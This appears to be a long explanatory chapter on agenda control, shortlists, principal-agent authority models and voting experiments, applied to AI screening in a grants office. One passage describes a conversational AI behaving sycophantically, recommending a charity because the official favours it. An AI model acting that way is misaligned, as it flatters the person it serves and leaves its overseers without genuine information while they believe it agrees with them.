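This example illustrates a general result. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) considered voters who differ on two or more dimensions, such as the size of a budget and how much of it goes to roads, and who prefer whatever is closest to their ideal. A chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other unless there is a policy that no other can beat, which requires an unlikely balance among the voters. In *General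 Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the theorem to much more general preferences. He also noted that the chain can end, as it does at W, at a policy that everybody likes less than some alternative.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out what an agenda setter would need to obtain any outcome, a power the theorem is often taken to imply. The setter must know every voter's preferences. Voters must follow those preferences in each vote, without planning for later ones, and support a new proposal even if they find it only slightly better. The setter must also be free to choose the order, hold as many votes as he likes, and make each proposal as different from the last as he likes.

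An ordinary rule of procedure can remove any of these last freedoms. Anglo-American parliamentary practice, for instance, normally requires the status quo to enter the voting last. Whatever survives the earlier rounds must then beat the status quo directly, so the setter does no better than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Feld and his co-authors also calculated how quickly a setter can pull a group away from the centre of opinion, using a construction called the yolk. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If its radius is zero, its centre is an unbeatable compromise, and if the radius is small, the centre is nearly unbeatable.

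With each vote, the setter can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. Suppose the radius is 1 and the status quo is 2 from the centre. To reach a policy 20 from the centre, the setter needs at least nine votes, and his proposals have to jump from one side of the issue space to the other. If custom also keeps each proposal within 6 of the current policy, then by the time he is 30 from the centre, another vote moves policy only about 0.2 further out. He can reach any policy more central than the status quo in at most two votes. Feld and his co-authors expected real groups to have small yolks. If they are right, a setter who could in theory reach any policy can't move far from the centre in a few votes.

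### Voters who look ahead

Voters may also foresee where the sequence will lead. As Ali and colleagues recount, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that far-sighted voters constrain a setter who must fix the whole agenda in advance. In the example with four policies, the best outcome such a setter can get is X.

Ali and colleagues found that this protection fails if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Suppose he has three rounds, starting from Z, and first proposes Y. If the voters refuse, he can use the remaining two rounds to move policy from Z to Y and then to X. If they accept, he can use those rounds to move it from Y to X and then to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y, and the same comparison makes them accept X in the second round. Voter 1 therefore rationally gives up Z, her favourite, for Y, the policy she likes least.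 All three voters would be better off refusing every proposal and keeping Z, but they cannot commit to doing so.

The result requires enough rounds and what Ali and colleagues call a "manipulable" problem, meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies differ on three or more dimensions, and typically fails with one or two. A setter can often create it by bundling issues or adding payments to particular groups. With such payments available, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

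The setter also needs the process to have a known end. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which negotiation can continue forever and the chance of reopening a decision severely limits the setter. They conclude that a setter without a natural deadline has reason to create one.

All these results are about groups. A panel of three reviewers who vote on awards one after another can be led around a cycle, but a single official with a consistent ranking cannot, because every swap she accepts leaves her better off. Someone who wants to control her choice has to keep options from her, as a shortlist does.

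### A shortlist of five

Suppose five projects apply and the official can fund one. She ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and would rather fund nothing than E. Whoever controls the filter ranks them D, C, B, A and does not want E funded. He knows her ranking, and the rules fix exactly how many files he must send her. She sees only those files and funds her favourite among them, or nothing.

| Length of the list | Files he sends | Project she funds |
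|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D, E | D |
| 3 | C, D, E | C |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | B |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | A |

With one file, she faces the closed rule again and accepts D, her least favourite acceptable project, because it is better than nothing. A list of two looks more generous but gives her the same result, because the added project, E, is one she would not choose. Each place after that forces the controller to include a project she likes better.

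The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how much choice it offers. If ten more hopeless applications had come in, the controller could send a list of 12 and still get D. Similarly, if the staff in the original grant office can find 20 applications that the official would never fund, they can fill half of her 40 places with those and the rest with their own favourites. She will fund exactly the 20 favourites if she prefers each of them to leaving money unspent. A rule that requires a longer shortlist helps only if someone also checks the quality of the applications on it.

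A better fallback also helps her. Suppose she can save the money for next year, when she expects to find something she likes less than B but more than C. She would then refuse both C and D, so a controller who can send only one file would have to send B.

The example assumes the two want opposite things. If the controller shared her ranking, she would get A from a list of any length.

A filter can even improve on a decision-maker's own judgment if both want the best project and both make mistakes. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One*, study an algorithm that passes some of the available items to a person, who sees only those and chooses one. In one of their models, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of items it puts in the wrong order. If there are three items and each such error halves the likelihood, the algorithm or the person alone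 would pick the best item 57 per cent of the time. If the algorithm drops its last choice and the person picks from the other two, they find the best item 60 per cent of the time. The algorithm sometimes removes a bad item that the person would have chosen, and the person sometimes corrects the algorithm's first choice.

The gain depends on the person and the algorithm making independent errors. Donahue and colleagues also modelled anchoring, where the person's own judgment shifts towards the algorithm's ranking, and found that the combination then always does worse. An official who wants a second opinion from the shortlist should probably see the list in random order.

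### Doubt, requests and rival filters

The controller in the shortlist example knows what the official will accept. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would rather fund nothing than D. He values D at 10, C at 7 and no award at 0. If he sends D alone, his expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If he sends C alone, he gets 7 for certain, because she will accept C either way. So he sends C. His uncertainty makes her better off than before, even if she would in fact have accepted D.

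*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) works out the general case. The status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the vetoer's ideal is v. If the proposer knows v, the result is the same as Romer and Rosenthal's on a different scale. He proposes 2v when v is below one half and 1 otherwise. Proposing 2v leaves the vetoer indifferent between the proposal and the status quo. If he doesn't know v, he may prefer to offer her a menu to choose from. When lower values of v are more likely than higher ones throughout the range from 0 to 1, his best menu is that whole range. The vetoer then gets her ideal if it is in the range, even though he writes the menu.

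The proposer's uncertainty about what the official wants doesn't always help her. If higher values of v are more likely, and the proposer only wants the average result to be as high as possible, he offers 1 and nothing else. Kartik and colleagues find that, among menus that offer a continuous range, he gives the official less choice when he believes she is more likely to agree with him, since he has less reason to fear a refusal.

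This gives an official some reason to keep her preferences private, which is hard to do if a program has learned them from her past awards. But a filter meant to serve her needs the same information to find the applications she would like. Training on her decisions makes the filter better at predicting her choices, and whether she benefits depends on what the configurer wants.

The right to request unseen files can do more for her. If she knows that all five projects exist and can call up any of them without effort, she asks for A, whatever is on the list. More realistically, a request might take an afternoon, which she would spend to replace C with A but not to replace B with A. A controller who knows this sends B. Her right to make a request has changed the result from D to B, even though she never makes one. An auditor who counted requests might therefore conclude that the right was useless.

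The threat works only if she has some idea of what she is missing. A one-line index of all the applications might be enough. In this example, even a blind request would probably get her a better project than D, since three of the four she can't see are better.

A second filter helps her only if its controller wants something different from what the first controller wants. Suppose each sends one file. If the second controller shares her ranking, he sends A and she funds it. If he likes C best, she funds C, because the first controller could get her to choose something else only by sending A or B, which the first controller likes even less than C. If both controllers like D best, she receives D twice. That could easily happen with two programs from the same vendor, or with programs from different vendors trained on the same past awards.

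Rivalry is much more effective if each controller mainly wants her to pick *his* file, as two vendors might if the agency paid them for each successful recommendation. D would then lose to C, C to B, and B to A. The standard theory assumed this kind of competition between candidates for office. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would bring budgets back to what the median voter wants or leave the setter with some monopoly power. In the shortlist example, the answer depends on whether the rivals care more about being chosen or about which project gets the money.

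## Models of information, workload and real authority

The official in the shortlist example knew at a glance how much she liked each project. In a real grants office, she would have to read the files to find out, and reading takes time. If she doesn't know which projects are good, she can lose control of the decision even with every option on her desk.

### Conclusions in place of evidence

Suppose a junior reader reads a 25-page application, has some doubts about the accounts, and writes "finances sound" on the cover. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this *uncertainty absorption*. Someone draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes it on instead of the evidence.

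The official receives the readers' conclusions without their doubts. If one reader is 80 per cent sure that the finances are sound and a colleague is 80 per cent sure that the plan will work, she is told simply that both are true. The chance of that is only 64 per cent if the two judgments are independent. She can discover this only by going back to the file, which is the work she hired the readers to do. Influence over the grant therefore shifts towards whoever first draws a conclusion from the evidence, who may be the most junior member of staff.

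A numerical score absorbs uncertainty in the same way, and it also directs attention. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe a 1954 study in which Simon and his collaborators looked at how managers in seven organisations used accounting figures. The managers used them as a score card, to see whether they were doing well, and also to pick out problems worth investigating. The second use always came together with the first. In the grant office, a 6 out of 10 rates an application and also influences whether the official opens the file that would show whether the 6 is right.

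Organisations accept this because attention is scarce. Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He argued that most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it. A new computer or department reduces everyone else's load only if it takes over more of their reading than it creates.

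By that standard, a program that turned 1,000 applications of 25 pages into two-page summaries would be a success, because it would reduce 25,000 pages to 2,000. It would save the staff's attention, but the official would have twice as much to read as before, when she read only the 40 shortlisted files, a total of 1,000 pages.

An organisation can add to its attention much more easily than a person can. *Organizations* makes this point in a passage that *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), a critique of a well-known theory of government decisions, describes as neglected. A person can follow only one part of a problem at a time, but an organisation can assign different people to any number of parts, or several people to the same part. If n teams work independently and each succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A reader who notices a deserving application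 70 per cent of the time misses three in ten. Two such readers working independently, either of whom may forward it, miss fewer than one in ten. They will also forward more files between them, but the official who receives the files can read no more than before.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole work out how much a superior will investigate and how hard a subordinate will work when each anticipates what the other will do. A *principal* and an *agent* (for example, an official and her assistant) face at least three projects that look identical until somebody investigates. They can carry out one project or none, and doing nothing is worth zero to both.

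The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth b to him, perhaps because it is less work or looks good on his CV. Their *congruence* is how well each person's favourite serves the other. The principal gets αB on average if the agent's favourite goes ahead, and the agent gets βb on average if hers does. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version the two are equal, and α is the probability that the principal and agent have the same favourite.

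With probability E, the principal's effort reveals what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns the same through his own effort with probability e. The disutility of effort is gₚ(E) for the principal and gₐ(e) for the agent, and each rises at an increasing rate as the probability of learning goes up. Because the principal has formal authority, there are three possible results.

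| Who is informed | Probability | Project chosen | Worth to principal | Worth to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, whether or not the agent is | E | Her favourite | B | βb |
| Only the agent | (1 − E)e | His favourite | αB | b |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) | None | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each gain by its probability and subtracting the cost of effort gives the two payoffs:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

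Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

The agent has real authority in the middle row because the principal, though free to refuse his proposal, does better by approving it. Suppose the three projects are worth 1, 0 and −4 to her and she cannot tell them apart. Choosing blindly would give her −1 on average, and refusing everything would give her 0. If α is 0.5, the agent's proposal gives her 0.5. She knows he proposed the project he prefers, but she approves it because both alternatives are worse, so rubber-stamping in this model involves no laziness or misplaced trust.

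It does depend on his proposal being worth something to her. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that her veto can help even when she knows nothing. If the agent might propose a project that would harm her, and he can prove which project that is, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled it out. The grants official could, for example, refuse any list without evidence that the charities are solvent.

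Each person keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. With g′ for the cost of a little more probability, the two conditions are

(1 − αe)B = g′ₚ(E)

(1 − E)b = g′ₐ(e).

In the first condition, the principal gets B if she becomes informed, but she would already have got αeB by relying on the agent. So she investigates less when he is likely to be informed and when their tastes agree. In the second, the agent's knowledge gets him his favourite only if she is uninformed, so he has less reason to investigate the more she does.

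Close supervision therefore discourages effort in the work Aghion and Tirole study, where the value lies in finding out what to do. More checking for embezzlement or tax evasion, by contrast, improves behaviour, because everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct.

### Why losing control can pay

In a worked example, B and b both equal 1, and the costs of effort are kE²/2 for the principal and e²/2 for the agent. These cost functions are simpler than the paper's, which rule out anyone becoming completely certain. The number k scales the principal's cost of effort and rises when she gets busier.

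The conditions become 1 − αe = kE and 1 − E = e. Together they give

E = (1 − α)/(k − α) and e = (k − 1)/(k − α).

| α | k | E | e | Agent controls the choice | No project | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

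(The principal's payoff equals the agent's chance of control when k is 2. That is an accident of the numbers.)

When α is 0.5, a busier principal loses most of her control but ends up better off. The agent works harder because she is less likely to overrule him, so they fail to find a project less often. The projects are worth slightly less to her, 0.51 on average instead of 0.56, but her effort now reduces her payoff by only 0.03 instead of 0.11. When α is 0.2, the agent also works harder, but mostly on finding projects she does not want, so she ends up worse off. When α is 0.4, the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

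Overload doesn't always help at α = 0.5 either. If k rises from 1.1 to 1.5, her payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.44. She was already investigating a great deal, and the agent's extra effort doesn't make up for what she can no longer find out.

She would gain from looking less, but when k is 2 the agent would not believe a promise to do so. Once he is working at 0.67, her best response is to investigate at 0.33, and he knows it. If she could commit to never looking, he would work at full effort and she would get 0.50. Aghion and Tirole remark that a promise to go and play golf would not be credible, but having too many subordinates is. They conclude that the best-run firm in their model always overloads its managers, meaning that one more subordinate would not be worth the attention he takes if everybody else's behaviour stayed the same.

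The principal could also give the agent the formal right to decide. With the simplified costs, he would then learn everything, she would stop investigating, and her payoff would be α. That is more than either result in the table when α is 0.5, and less than either when α is 0.2. The paper's own cost assumptions rule out this extreme, but under them the transfer of formal authority still makes the agent work harder and the principal investigate less.

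All these results depend on α, and an official whose assistant has done the reading for years may not know its value.

### Urgency, reputation and several superiors

Urgency, like workload, is a source of real authority in the paper. Suppose the principal can investigate only after the agent has made a proposal, and that a project earns the same amount every week until it becomes obsolete. She loses αB for each week of delay, but she may discover a better project, worth an extra (1 − α)B for each remaining week. If her chance of discovering it is initially 10 per cent a week and she doesn't discount the future, she should approve at once any project that will last less than 10α/(1 − α) weeks. This threshold is 10 weeks when α is 0.5 and 40 weeks when it is 0.8.

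A deadline can leave the grants official with a bad fallback if she refuses to sign, as described earlier. It can also leave her no time to check the assistant's list. An assistant whose favourites differ from hers therefore has reason to submit the list late, though Aghion and Tirole point out that she might then take lateness as a warning and look more closely.

A superior who deals with many subordinates may also want a reputation for interfering only in important matters. She then approves some proposals even though she knows of alternatives she prefers, because overruling them would discourage other subordinates from trying to develop their own. This differs from rubber-stamping because she is informed and could have chosen the alternative.

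Having several superiors can help the agent or hurt him. If ten partners share the profits equally, each gets a tenth of the benefit of checking and would rather another partner did it. With the quadratic costs used above, total checking falls. But if each partner can do a little checking with almost no effort and can't do any more than that, ten of them will find out more than one would. When the superiors want different things, any of them may veto the project, or the agent may play them off against each other.

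Giving the agent a share of the profit increases his real authority in two ways. He is more likely to have a proposal, and the principal checks less because she has less to fear from it. Aghion and Tirole think this could explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s left its mature businesses alone under strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

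They admit that real authority itself is hard to measure. One of their suggestions is to look at whom outsiders court. If experienced charities court the assistant more than the official, the assistant probably has the real authority.

### Advice from someone with different interests

An assistant often has more to report than which project he prefers. Aghion and Tirole call information *hard* if the person who receives it can verify it and *soft* if she can't. An application with bank statements attached is hard information, while a summary that says "finances sound" is soft. Uncertainty absorption turns hard information into soft, so the official then needs a reason to believe it.

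Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that soft advice becomes vaguer as interests diverge. Suppose a charity's true need is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100,000, and only the assistant knows it. The official wants the grant to match the need, while the assistant wants it to be £10,000 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the grant and the amount they want, so one large miss is worse for them than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

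If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would overstate the need by £10,000. She would expect this and subtract £10,000, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures. He can still credibly send two rough messages, "small" if the need is below £30,000 and "large" if it is above. She then pays the middle of the range he indicates, either £15,000 or £65,000. When the need is exactly £30,000, he would like a grant of £40,000, which is halfway between her two responses, so he has no reason to lie. With this much disagreement, he could not credibly send three different messages. If he wanted £25,000 more than she did, he could not credibly send even two.

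Wouter Dessein asked in 2002 whether the official should then give up the decision. According to *Behavioural feasible set*, he found that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In the example, the official does better by delegating, even though the agent overspends. With grants measured in thousands of pounds, her average squared error is 308 if she keeps the decision and hears "small" or "large". It is 100 if the agent decides, because every grant is then exactly 10 too high.

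If he wanted £30,000 more, she could learn nothing from his advice and would pay every charity £50,000. Her average squared error would be 833, lower than the 900 she would get by handing over the decision. Handing it over is better only when they disagree by less than about £29,000.

Formal authority therefore has a drawback, because the person who might be overruled becomes guarded. Aghion and Tirole find a similar effect when an agent already has information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. The agent gains from telling her only if β is greater than e. With α at 0.5 and k at 2, e is 0.67, so an assistant whose β is 0.5 keeps quiet. If he had the formal right to decide, he would lose nothing by telling her, since her knowledge would matter only when he had none.

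### When AI investigates for the principal

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI system to Aghion and Tirole's model to do the principal's investigation. E is now the probability that the system learns which project she prefers, and the investigation takes no effort from her once she has the system. The human agent still has his own preferred project and chooses his own effort. α and β therefore still describe the principal and the human agent, while the AI system is assumed to share the principal's preferences.

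If the system has the final say, the human agent's effort still satisfies (1 − E)b = g′ₐ(e). The better the system is, the less he investigates. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

A free and useful system can leave the principal worse off because the human agent reduces his effort. Suppose B = b = 1, the agent's cost of effort is e²/2, and α = 0.8. Working alone, he always learns what the projects are worth, and the principal gets 0.80. She then introduces a system that succeeds half the time, and she gives it the final say. His effort falls from 1 to 0.5, and she gets 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.70. With these numbers, she gains from the system only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

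She can limit the damage by leaving the final say with him, so that the system decides only when he has nothing to propose. If β is 0.5, his effort then falls only to 0.75, and her payoff is 0.725.

The example favours the human by assuming that he never fails when he works alone. If b is 0.6 instead of 1, he succeeds alone 60 per cent of the time and the principal gets 0.48. Giving the same system the final say now raises her payoff to 0.62, although he again halves his effort. In this model, the danger is greatest for organisations whose people are already very good at the job and share the organisation's aims, and much smaller for others.

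Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may want an "unreliable AI", less capable than the technology allows, to keep her staff attentive. Where an employee has the final say, she may even want an "antagonistic AI", biased towards projects he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid relying on its recommendation. Both conclusions follow from the model, but it leaves out how employees would feel about a manager who deliberately installed such a system.

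A more serious limitation for filters is that the AI either identifies the right project or makes no recommendation, except in this variation with a biased system. A screening program, by contrast, scores every application, including those it gets wrong.

### When software replaces the assistant

In the grant office, the software instead does the assistant's reading, and the official remains, with her own opinions and limited time. The same equations apply, but some of the variables need new definitions.

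The program has no interests of its own, so α cannot measure how closely they match the official's. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies principal-agent theory to public administration, argues that an AI system's output can still diverge from the principal's goals because of biased training data, specification errors or badly defined objectives. On that view, α measures how well the program's criteria serve the official. If an engineer wrote the criteria, α describes her agreement with the engineer. If the program learned from past awards, α describes her agreement with her predecessors. If the criteria result from a coding error, α does not reflect her agreement with anyone, but the error still determines what she receives.

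α and e also have separate causes with a human assistant, who may be selfish or ignorant. A program's bad choice could come from a wrong objective or a poor prediction, and the official can't tell which from the list. More data might fix a poor prediction, but if the objective is wrong, it would only make the program better at pursuing it.

A program's design fixes its e, so e doesn't rise when the official is busy. This removes the main benefit of overload. In the earlier example with α at 0.5, if a program succeeds two-thirds of the time whatever the official does, her payoff falls from 0.44 to 0.38 when k rises from 2 to 5. With a human assistant, who would have worked harder, it rose to 0.48. An agency that keeps its officials overloaded because this always made the staff work harder would have to reconsider once software did the reading.

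Now her own effort falls as α rises. If k is 2 and the program always knows its best candidate, she investigates with probability 0.25 when α is 0.5, and with probability 0.05 when α is 0.9. Both choices are sensible if she is right about α. If she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, she gets 0.24 instead of the 0.36 she could have had by checking more. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because she checks so little.

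The people behind the program may still respond to her. A vendor that is paid when grants succeed has a reason to improve the scoring, and in that case b, β and e describe the vendor. It is harder to give the program itself incentives. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives has to understand what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds to rewards as people do.

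Conversation is also a less dependable remedy. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but mention that a principal could raise it through recruitment, training and career design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human subordinates pick up the purposes behind an instruction from training and working in the organisation, and that a manager can ask them whether they see why it matters. It argues that an AI agent's principal has to set out those purposes in advance, in a form she can inspect afterwards. The official may find this difficult, since she has probably never had to write down what makes a charity promising.

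### Biased programs and biased advisers

A fixed program has one advantage over Crawford and Sobel's adviser. If it always puts a charity's need £10,000 too high, and the official knows this, she can subtract £10,000 to get the exact figure. The human assistant would notice her correction and change his advice, whereas the program's rule stays the same until somebody changes the settings.

But the configurer can choose a rule that serves him even when the official knows exactly what it is. *Behavioural feasible set* counts such choices about what information to present, called information design, among the hazards of AI that selects options for managers. Suppose 30 of 100 applications deserve a grant, and the official will fund any application with at least a 50% chance of deserving one. She would fund none if she knew nothing about individual applications, and only the 30 deserving ones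 if she knew everything. A configurer who wants as many awards as possible can have the program mark all 30 deserving applications and 30 undeserving ones as "recommended". Half of the recommended applications deserve a grant, so she funds all 60.

She has made no mistake, given what she knows. But if a good grant gains as much as a bad one wastes, the grant programme achieves nothing overall, and the configurer gets twice as many awards as the evidence justifies. To do better, she needs the program's underlying scores or the files, rather than a more accurate description of the label.

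Conversational AI systems may be more flexible than a scoring rule, but that flexibility does not necessarily help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that such an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If the official mentions a favourite charity before asking for a recommendation, the system may recommend that charity because she favours it. Their preferences would then appear highly congruent, although the recommendation would have given her no new information.

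### How much authority to give a program

The same work covers the question of how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. This is Aghion and Tirole's workload problem again. Gans (2017) had already asked, under the heading "Inattention and Real Machine Authority" in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, what happens if a person's judgment gets worse as they monitor more situations. Cheap software makes the problem worse, because an agency can add a tenth program without hiring anyone, leaving its official less time to oversee each one.

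*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting authority directly. It models how much authority an AI recommendation should receive relative to an organisation's validated procedures and internal controls, and the answer varies with the quality of the information. Trust would depend mainly on outside validation and the risks involved, rather than on the system's stated confidence. This is sensible, but an organisation can assign only formal authority this way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority results from what the principal doesn't know. If the official has no opinion of her own, a rule that gives the program's list 30 per cent of the weight will do little to limit the list's influence.

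Outside validation also has to measure the agent's success rate before anyone corrects its work. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models a delegation with a principal, an agent, a set of permitted tasks and a corrector who reviews some of the agent's output. The model requires separate success rates for before and after correction, because the second depends on both the agent's competence and the corrector's diligence. Suppose a program judges 70 per cent of applications correctly and a clerk repairs two-thirds of its mistakes, so that the office's record shows 90 per cent. If the official concludes from that record that the program no longer needs the clerk and removes him, accuracy will fall to 70 per cent.

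*Minimal Oversight* would therefore base the program's authority on the 70. Somebody in the grant office would first have to find that number. The official may correct many mistakes in the 40 files that reach her, but her corrections give no information about the other 960. Someone would also have to read a random sample of those.

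## Laboratory experiments on agendas, authority and automated advice

The models assume that people vote for what they want, investigate when it is worth the effort, and discount advice from someone whose interests differ from their own. Experimenters began to test these assumptions in the 1970s. The best-known test of agenda control started with a real vote about aeroplanes.

### The flying club

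*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how a large flying club chose a new fleet. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members had strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Charles Plott and Michael Levine, two professors who belonged to the club, had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They took that chance, and the club voted for the fleet they wanted.

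Their agenda divided the fleets into groups, and each vote eliminated a group rather than comparing one fleet with another. A simplified example with invented numbers, for a club of 100 members, shows how much this can matter.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All small planes | Mixed fleet | All large planes |
| 35 | All large planes | Mixed fleet | All small planes |
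| 25 | Mixed fleet | All small planes | All large planes |

The mixed fleet would beat an all-small fleet by 60 votes to 40 and an all-large fleet by 65 to 35. But suppose the agenda starts with a vote on whether the planes should all be the same size. If members vote for the group that contains their favourite, 75 say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet. The all-small fleet then beats the all-large one by 65 to 35. If the first vote had been on whether to buy only large planes, 65 members would have said no, and the mixed fleet would then have beaten the all-small fleet.

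This only works if enough people vote in that simple way. A member who wants large planes might vote no because she realises that a yes will end in small ones, her worst result. If 26 of the 75 vote against the group containing their favourite, the mixed fleet survives by 51 to 49. Plott and Levine allowed for this by treating each member as choosing at random among several rules, such as picking the group with the favourite or avoiding the group with the worst option. An agenda designer then needs a good guess about how common each rule is, but doesn't have to know how any particular member will vote.

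One meeting cannot show that the agenda caused the result, because the club might have chosen that fleet anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory committees in which they controlled the members' preferences and could vary the agenda. They concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental", but *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* describes the range of circumstances in which an agenda can control a group as "not yet known".

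Members of the laboratory committees could hardly talk to each other, an obvious weakness of the experiments. In a real club, people talk before the vote, and somebody may notice where the agenda is heading. Several theories and some related experiments suggested that an agenda would matter less as members communicated more. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, using a design known as "chocolate pizza" that they built to encourage discussion. The agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose.

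The example above shows why this is less surprising than it sounds. Talking would help the 60 members who prefer the mixed fleet to small planes find each other. But 35 of them would still have to vote against the group of options that includes their favourite, large planes, while it could still be chosen. Once the mixed fleet has been eliminated, discussion can't bring it back.

### When only one member can make proposals

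The designer of an elimination agenda has finished by the time the meeting starts, while under a closed rule somebody controls the proposals throughout. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared committees in which any member could move an amendment with committees in which only one member, the convener, could make proposals. Under both rules, a proposal needed a majority to pass.

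The participants were MBA students from two of Kormendi's economics classes at the University of Chicago, divided into committees of five. (Kormendi and Plott count 21 committees but list the results of 20.) Each committee had to agree on a point on a plane. Each member had an ideal point and scored more the closer the result was to it. If the committee didn't agree, the result was a distant point that gave every member a very low score.

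The students played for course credit instead of money. Kormendi and Plott compared each student with students who had the same ideal point in other committees. The top fifth received two points towards their grade and the next fifth received one. This way nobody gained from making the other members of their own committee do badly.

One member's ideal point, the centre, would beat any other point in a majority vote, so committees should end up there if anyone can amend. The seven committees under ordinary majority rule started with a motion more than 100 units from the centre and finished an average of 2.2 units from it. Choosing the first motion therefore gave nobody a visible advantage when everyone could amend.

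The convener had an advantage. In eight committees, the convener's ideal point was 131 units from the centre. Kormendi and Plott's results show that these committees moved about a third of the way towards it on average, ranging from no movement in one committee to nearly two-thirds of the way in another. Five other committees had a different convener, whose ideal point was only 47 units from the centre, and these moved about an eighth of the way on average.

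In one of those five, the other members passed a proposal without the convener's vote, and it was even further from his ideal than the centre was. This should not have happened, because only the convener could make proposals. Kormendi and Plott suspect that the committee misunderstood the rules or that the convener gave up his powers.

With a fallback this bad, Romer and Rosenthal's budget setter would get his own ideal rather than a third of the way to it. The convener's position was weaker because his offers were not final. He could propose as often as he liked, so the others could keep refusing and lose only time. They could also tell each other which points they preferred. The students were classmates, and a convener who insisted on his own ideal would have had to see them again at the next lecture.

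Kormendi and Plott's own explanation uses the *core*, the set of results that no group with the power to pass something else would want to replace. The core is the centre under majority rule, but under the closed rule it is the whole line from the centre to the convener's ideal, because a majority wants to move one way along the line and the convener will only propose moves the other way. The committees ended close to this line, about 5 or 6 units away on average. The theory does not predict where on the line they will stop, which is the most important question for measuring the convener's power.

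Fairness could also explain such results. In an earlier closed-rule experiment by Mark Isaac and Plott, the predicted outcome also looked fair to some participants, so it was unclear whether they chose it because of the rules or because they thought it was right. Kormendi and Plott's design partly deals with this. The committees had the same five sets of preferences whoever was convener, so a change of convener should not have changed which results were fair, yet the results shifted toward what the convener preferred.

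### Who goes first

A committee chair may control only the order of votes, with no power to propose or block anything. If the proposals are unrelated and the members are selfish, the order should make no difference. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) designed a game in which the order can matter only if members do each other favours.

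Three people vote on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gives one member 6 points and takes 2 points from each of the other two. Selfish voters would reject every proposal, because two of the three members lose from it. If all three pass, however, each member gains 2 points overall. That can only happen if members vote for somebody else's proposal and trust that person to return the favour. They cannot talk to each other or make binding promises.

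The 225 participants were students at the University of Konstanz. They played 12 rounds with new partners each time and earned about €12.50 on average. In sessions with 120 of them, a chair in each committee chose the order. For the other 105, a computer chose it at random. In some sessions, members saw how each person had voted, and in others they saw only the result.

The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that cost them points.

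| Who set the order | Ballot | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Secret | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair | Secret | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Computer | Open | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair | Open | 75% | 51% | 28% |

In every version, a proposal does much better when it is voted on first than when it is voted on last. By the third vote, the other two members have nothing left to gain from the proposal's owner. A proposal needs only one vote besides its owner's. If the other two voted independently, a proposal in a committee with a chair and open ballots would pass about 94 per cent of the time in first place and 48 per cent in third. With secret ballots, the figures would be 70 and 36 per cent.

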